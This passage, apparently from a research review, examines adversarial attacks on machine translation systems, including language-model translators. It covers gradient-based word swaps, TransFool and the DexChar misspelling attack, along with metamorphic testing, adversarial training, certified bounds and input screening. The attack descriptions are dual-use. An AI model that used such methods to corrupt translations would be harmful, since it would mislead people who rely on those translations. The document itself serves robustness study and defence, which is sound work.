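Some researchers doubt that word swaps are a serious threat, even to older systems. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev, 2023) tested Marian and mBART-50 and concluded that modern translation models are "only slightly vulnerable". Its three main attacks were gradient-based token swaps, an attack using a model trained to predict BLEU, and random edits such as swapping letters.

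Like Michel and colleagues, they compared the damage to the translation with the damage to the source, and in most of their attacks the two were about equal. The table shows source similarity minus translation similarity for two of the methods, each at its best setting. A higher number means a more effective attack.

| Similarity score | Gradient-guided token swaps | Random edits |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | .11 | .20 |
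| chrF | .13 | .25 |
| METEOR | .24 | .27 |
| Paraphrase similarity | .00 | .06 |
| BERTScore | −.01 | −.01 |

How robust the systems appear depends heavily on the score used. The translations changed more than the sources when measured by word and letter overlap, but there was little or no difference by the last two scores, which compare vectors from language models. Those scores are less affected by harmless rewording, but they can also barely change when a single important word is wrong.

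Another weakness of the test is that it measures how much a translation changed, not whether it became wrong. If swapping one word in the source causes one serious mistranslation, the source and the translation have changed by similar amounts, so the attack appears to have failed. In the river example, if replacing "bank" with "shore" caused "watched" to be translated as "bewachten" ("guarded"), the test would count this as a proportionate change.

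The gradient attack also produced poor swaps. In the paper's example, it replaced "gallon" with "ormoneon", which isn't a word, and the model translated that into Russian as "hormone". An attack limited to natural English words might do better or worse, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond to a swap like "bank" for "shore".

TransFool's high success rate on other Marian models doesn't contradict these results. Sadrizadeh and colleagues judged success by the loss in BLEU alone, while Burnyshev and colleagues asked whether the translation changed more than the source. Neither test included a translator built on a large language model.

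### Language models and typing errors

The best evidence that newer translators are more robust comes from tests with misspellings. Peters and Martins added four kinds of typo to texts in several languages and scored the translations with COMET, a learned quality metric. They compared the small OPUS models with NLLB and two language models, Tower and GPT-3.5. The table covers English to French, and its last two columns estimate how many points each system would lose if every word contained an error.

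| System | COMET, clean text | Loss, two letters swapped | Loss, neighbouring key pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | 18.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 |

The four systems perform nearly equally on clean text, but misspellings make OPUS's translations much worse and GPT-3.5's only slightly worse. Many of the published attacks, including TransFool and the Hybrid Attentive Attack, used small models similar to OPUS, so their success rates may overstate how easily an attacker could disrupt a current system.

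A decoder-only design doesn't explain the improvement, because NLLB has an encoder and a decoder and is still far more robust than OPUS. Size and the number of languages aren't enough to explain it either. Swapped letters hurt M2M-1.2B, another multilingual model, nearly as much as they hurt OPUS, but an NLLB model of about the same size did much better. On tasks other than translation, *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) found that two older decoder-only models, BLOOM and Falcon, were more vulnerable to real typos than the encoder-decoder model mT5.

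Resistance to typos doesn't imply resistance to word swaps. A model can correctly interpret "bnak" as "bank", but when an attacker substitutes a different real word, there is no misspelling to correct.

The ability to guess an intended word could even be a disadvantage. NLLB translated "will not mince to people" as "not helpful", replacing an odd phrase with a plausible one. This helps when the odd word is a misspelling but causes an error when it is deliberate. It is still unclear whether language models do this more often than older translation systems, and finding out would require word swaps that keep the source natural and its meaning intact.

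## How can developers find and reduce these failures?

Developers can use metamorphic testing to look for translation errors without a reference translation. The assumption is that similar source sentences should have similar translations. A tester swaps one word in a sentence, translates both versions, and flags the pair if the translations differ by more than a set amount.

A test that compares translations before and after a word substitution flags a real error if replacing "bank" with "shore" turns "beobachteten" ("watched") into "bewachten" ("guarded"). It also flags the correct change from "rive" to "rivage" in French, and it misses any mistake that appears in both translations.

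Shao and colleagues describe PatInv, a tool that reverses the test. It changes the meaning of the source sentence and flags the pair if the translation stays the same. This would have caught Google's unchanged translation when "lost" replaced "win" in the Biden sentence. But PatInv tested more than 10,000 changed sentences and found only about 100 bugs.

### Choosing which word to test

The testing tools CAT, TransRepair and SIT choose which words to replace regardless of how much each word affects the translation. Shao and colleagues kept each tool's replacement rule and bug criterion but chose the words in two other ways. WALI uses attention to trace the least certain target tokens back to the source, and GRI picks the source tokens with the largest gradients. The researchers tested a Helsinki English-to-Chinese Transformer that they had trained further on news commentary.

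In the "nearly collapsed eight years ago" sentence, CAT's four number swaps revealed no bug. WALI selected "ago", and replacing it with "back" changed the Chinese for "collapsed" from a word for a system breaking down to one for a structure physically collapsing. GRI selected "retreated" from an earlier part of the sentence, and replacing it with "moved" produced a clause about the government escaping a predicament, which the source doesn't mention.

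The table shows results on 2,001 news sentences, with the test set to flag any pair of translations whose BLEU score against each other is below .906. For each method, the researchers labelled a sample of 343 to 370 pairs by hand. The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of pairs flagged by the share of flags that were real errors.

| Replacement rule | Words chosen by | Tests | Flagged | False alarms among flags | Real errors per 100 tests |
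|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | CAT | 9,942 | 47.5% | 24% | 36 |
| CAT | GRI | 7,146 | 51.3% | 21% | 41 |
| CAT | WALI | 8,830 | 55.2% | 20% | 44 |
| TransRepair | TransRepair | 5,605 | 43.6% | 22% | 34 |
| TransRepair | GRI | 3,194 | 46.5% | 16% | 39 |
| TransRepair | WALI | 3,710 | 42.9% | 18% | 35 |

Selecting words by attention found the most errors per test with CAT's replacements but made almost no difference with TransRepair's. With TransRepair's replacements, WALI had a slightly lower flag rate than TransRepair on all four similarity measures in the study, which contradicts the paper's claim that both new methods "always outperform" the existing tools. One likely reason for the weaker result is TransRepair's small dictionary, which had usable substitutes for only 3,194 of the 18,387 tokens that GRI selected.

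TransRepair also flagged more pairs in total, 2,441 compared with 1,485 for GRI and 1,593 for WALI, because it ran more tests. Careful selection therefore helps most when a developer can run only a limited number of tests. The methods complement each other, since most of the words behind the bugs that GRI and WALI found were ones CAT had not replaced.

The improvement over SIT is less convincing. SIT compares the grammatical structure of translations and reports only the three that differ most, which limits how many bugs it can report. On 100 sentences from CNN politics articles, SIT flagged 143 of 1,635 tests (8.7%), GRI flagged 164 of 1,081 (15.2%), and WALI flagged 154 of 1,091 (14.1%). The counts are similar, so the rates differ mainly because GRI and WALI ran fewer tests. When GRI and WALI selected ten words per sentence instead of five, each ran over 2,000 tests but still flagged only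 about 150, so their rates fell to about 7.5%.

### False alarms

On the news sentences, 16% to 41% of flags were false alarms, depending on the similarity measure and how the words were chosen. BLEU gave the fewest false alarms, and TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight, gave the most. The measures detected at least 96% of the errors the researchers labelled, largely because the thresholds are strict. One changed word in the middle of a 20-word translation is enough to push BLEU below the cutoff.

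In one false alarm, GRI replaced "the" with "it" in "But the finding was not distributed", which made the English ungrammatical. The test flagged the Chinese translation even though it kept the right meaning and only used a different word for "this".

Shao and colleagues found more bugs in short sentences and suggest that these give the model too little context. The strict thresholds could also explain the result, since one changed word is a larger share of a short translation and lowers its similarity score more.

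Language models are also harder to test because their output can vary from run to run. When the researchers gave Llama 3 the same sentence twice, it produced two different translations, one of which garbled a quotation. If a translation changes after a token is swapped, the change may be due to chance. A tester can turn off random sampling, or translate the original several times first to measure how much the output varies. The researchers didn't try WALI on Llama 3 because the model has no cross-attention, but the method that Fuxa and Macháček used to select attention heads might now make this possible.

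Researchers asked Llama 3 to write test sentences by replacing one random word with a synonym. On the CNN business articles, BLEU flagged 449 of Llama 3's 500 sentences. Many of these flags may be false alarms, because the model sometimes changed much more than one word. In one case, it added "Panic set in" to the start of a sentence.

A model trained to write difficult test sentences can also overfit to the score used to train it. Zogaj and colleagues trained one version of their rewriting model to lower the Sentinel score, which is computed from the source text alone. Its texts had the lowest Sentinel scores of any version, but their translations scored slightly better on COMET than those of the originals (.66 against .63). The most effective version was trained on the average COMET score of two translation systems. Even then, training for too long made a model repeat itself, and one late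 version used the word pair "high high" 1,965 times.

### Training on swapped sentences

Once developers have found weaknesses, they can use adversarial training, which adds attacked sentences to the training data together with the correct translations. The method of Cheng and colleagues works as follows for a source sentence x and its reference translation y:

1. Choose about a quarter of the source positions at random.
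2. For each position, have a language model propose the ten most likely words. Pick the one whose embedding differs from the original's in the direction that most increases the translation loss. This gives the changed source x′.
3. The decoder normally trains with the correct target prefix as its input. Change about half of the words in this input in a similar way, mainly those that attend to the swapped source words. This gives the changed decoder input z′.
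4. Train the model to produce the original reference from both changed inputs, by lowering L_robust = −log p(y | x′, z′).
5. Add this loss to the ordinary translation loss and the losses of the two language models, so that the model also keeps learning from unchanged sentences.

For example, thanks to step 3, a decoder that has chosen the wrong article for "shore" should still translate the rest of the sentence correctly.

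The researchers tested a Chinese-to-English Transformer on sentences in which they had replaced random words with similar ones. For each sentence, they kept the most fluent of 100 changed versions. The table shows BLEU scores against the original references.

| Share of words replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 44.59 | 41.54 | 38.84 | 35.71 |
| Adversarial training | 46.95 | 44.20 | 41.71 | 39.89 |

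Adversarial training is ahead by 4.2 points when 15% of the words are replaced, but more than half of that lead also appears on clean text. The test also uses random swaps, so it doesn't show how well the model would perform against an attacker who searches for its weaknesses.

Swapping source words alone raised BLEU on clean text by a surprisingly small 0.15, while changing the decoder's input raised it by 1.2. Replacing half of the source words instead of a quarter made the results worse in every setting.

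The method keeps the same reference translation when it changes the source. This is right for true synonyms, but if "lost" replaces "win", it trains the model to ignore the difference, which is the mistake Google made. The language model that proposes replacements can still suggest such swaps. Updating the reference along with the source, as Lai and colleagues do in their attack, would reduce this risk.

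### Preparing for more than one attack

Zeng and Xiong used the same framework to test whether developers should train a model on the attack they expect it to face. They fine-tuned three copies of a trained English-to-Chinese Transformer, each on swaps at positions chosen by a different method. The table gives BLEU scores under each attack.

| Positions in training chosen by | Random attack | Gradient attack | Attention attack |
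|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 19.2 | 22.2 | 17.4 |
| Random draw | 25.0 | 28.9 | 22.2 |
| Gradient | 23.6 | 28.6 | 21.3 |
| Attention | 24.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 |

All three copies became much more robust to all three attacks. Training on attention-based swaps worked best against the attention attack, but random swaps worked best against the other two, including the gradient attack. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on swapped words, however they are chosen, since random swaps provide 4.8 of the 5.9 points gained against the attention attack.

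A developer who doesn't know what attack to expect should therefore start with random positions and perhaps add some high-attention ones. The differences between the three copies are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between runs or how well the copies translate unchanged text. All three attacks choose replacements the same way, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help against attacks that choose them differently.

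A more recent experiment shows how poorly protection against one kind of change can carry over to others. *Extend Adversarial Policy Against Neural Machine Translation via Unknown Token* (Zou, Huang and Chen, 2025) introduces DexChar, an attack that combines word swaps with misspellings. DexChar builds on an earlier attack in which a reinforcement-learning agent moves through the sentence and decides which tokens to replace. The agent earns a reward for damaging the translation, and a second model stops it if the changed source no longer matches the reference.

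DexChar also lets the agent turn any token into a string outside the victim's vocabulary. It first tries substituting a character with the same sound. If that fails, it swaps neighbouring letters in longer words, or replaces a character in shorter ones with one that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard. As a last resort, it repeats letters. Zou and colleagues had to train the second model on some misspelled sentences, since it would otherwise reject misspellings that a human reader could easily understand.

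The new option helps most when few word swaps are available. In one Chinese-to-English model, common tokens averaged only about one close neighbour each. DexChar lowered that model's score on BLEURT, a learned quality metric, by 15.9 points, compared with 5.8 for the earlier attack. GPT-3.5 rated over 90% of the changed sentences as still matching the reference for both attacks. In another model, where tokens had more than five neighbours, DexChar did slightly less damage than the earlier attack.

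The researchers then trained the first model further on examples from each attack. The table gives its translation scores, where higher is better.

| Further training on | Unchanged text | Random misspellings | Mostly word swaps | Swaps and misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.1 | 16.4 | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Earlier attack | 22.7 | 16.1 | 22.6 | 17.3 |
| DexChar | 21.9 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 22.1 |

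Training on the earlier attack, which mostly swaps words, nearly undid the damage from that attack but didn't help against misspellings. Training on DexChar helped in all three attacked conditions but lowered the score on unchanged text by 1.2 points, a considerable loss for a system that rarely faces attacks. The DexChar-trained model also scored slightly higher on text with swaps and misspellings than on unchanged text, so it may have learned patterns specific to DexChar.

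Adversarial training is also used outside translation. *destroR* (2025) reports that this training made meaning-preserving attacks on Bangla language models less successful. MuRIL, a model for several Indian languages, was more robust than models dedicated to Bangla.

### What a guarantee can cover

Adversarial training can't test every combination of word swaps. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed a few substitutes for many of the words in film reviews a few hundred words long, and counted a median of 10³¹ variants per review. They trained classifiers for which they could prove that none of these variants would change a correct answer.

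Their method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each number inside the model can take:

1. List the allowed substitutes for each word, at most eight in these experiments.
2. For each coordinate of the word vectors, record the smallest and largest value among the original and its substitutes. If "bank" has .2, "shore" .5 and "embankment" .9, the interval runs from .2 to .9.
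3. Work out the smallest and largest possible output of each layer from the intervals of the layer before.
4. If the correct answer wins even in the worst case at the end, no combination of allowed swaps can change it.

The intervals can become much wider than the values that real swaps produce. For attention, the largest possible weight of a word combines its own highest score u with the lowest scores l of all other words:

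largest weight = exp(u) / [exp(u) + Σ exp(l)]

With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the last word has a weight of .71. If every score can move by .5 in either direction, the interval for that weight is .48 to .87. The weight reaches either end only if the other three scores all move in the opposite direction from the last word's score, which perhaps no actual swap would cause.

Training the model to keep its worst-case loss low makes the intervals tighter. The best review classifier trained this way was guaranteed to stay correct on 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews, and it was correct on 75.0% after a search for harmful swaps. An ordinary classifier of the same design was correct on only 7.9% after the same search. However, the training lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%. The guarantee also covers only the listed substitutes, so it doesn't apply if an attacker uses any other word.

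Giving all similar words the same vector can also give opposites the same vector, because links between similar words form long chains. When Jia and colleagues merged each chain into one group, the largest group contained 19,122 words, including both "good" and "bad".

They leave open whether the method can give useful bounds for translation. A model that always chooses the most probable next token is guaranteed to produce the same translation only if, at every step, the lowest possible probability of the right token exceeds the highest possible probability of every other token. If each step independently had a 95% chance of meeting this condition, a 20-step translation would meet it at every step only 36% of the time. Once one step fails, the target prefix can also vary, which widens the intervals for all later steps.

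Guaranteeing an unchanged translation may also be the wrong goal. A review stays positive when "film" becomes "movie", but a correct French translation may have to change when "bank" becomes "shore". A useful guarantee would have to cover a set of acceptable translations, which is hard to list in full. Later work on word substitution in language models includes *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026), which focuses on certified robustness.

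### Checks when a translation is requested

A translation service can also screen the source text before translating it, which doesn't require retraining the model. The easiest check is to flag text with high perplexity. This would catch clumsy swaps, but fluent ones would pass. The two-phase texts of Kalikman and colleagues had a slightly lower average perplexity than the originals, so no cutoff could reliably separate them. A grammar checker would do no better against the rewrites of Zogaj and colleagues, in which LanguageTool found an average of 1.36 errors per text, compared with 3.45 in the originals.

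Looking at the least probable word in a sentence, instead of the average probability of all its words, would make a single odd swap easier to spot. But it would also flag rare names and technical terms, and miss replacements that a masked language model chose because they fit the context.

False alarms are a serious problem if attacks are rare. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 is an attack, and a screen catches half of the attacks but also flags 5% of ordinary sentences. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be a real attack. Such a screen might be useful for deciding which texts a human translator should check, but not for blocking text automatically.

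Developers can also paraphrase the source several times, translate every version and compare the results, though this takes more computation. If the translation of "They sat on the shore and watched the river" contains "bewachten" ("guarded"), but the translations of the paraphrases all use verbs for looking, the first translation is suspect. This is metamorphic testing applied to a live request. It can work because a paraphrase may remove the word that caused the error.

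Shao and colleagues' thresholds would be far too strict for this purpose. In their tests on ordinary news sentences, BLEU flagged 43% to 55% of one-word swaps, and full paraphrases should change the wording of a translation even more. A service would need to compare the translations' meanings, for example by asking a language model whether they contradict each other. It would also have to pay for several translations of every sentence.

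The check fails when all the versions share an error. If every paraphrase of "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" keeps "hot spring", the system may translate "spring" as a source of water every time. The paraphrasing model can also misread the source. If it rewrites "bank" as "bench", the paraphrases will support the wrong German translation, "Bank".
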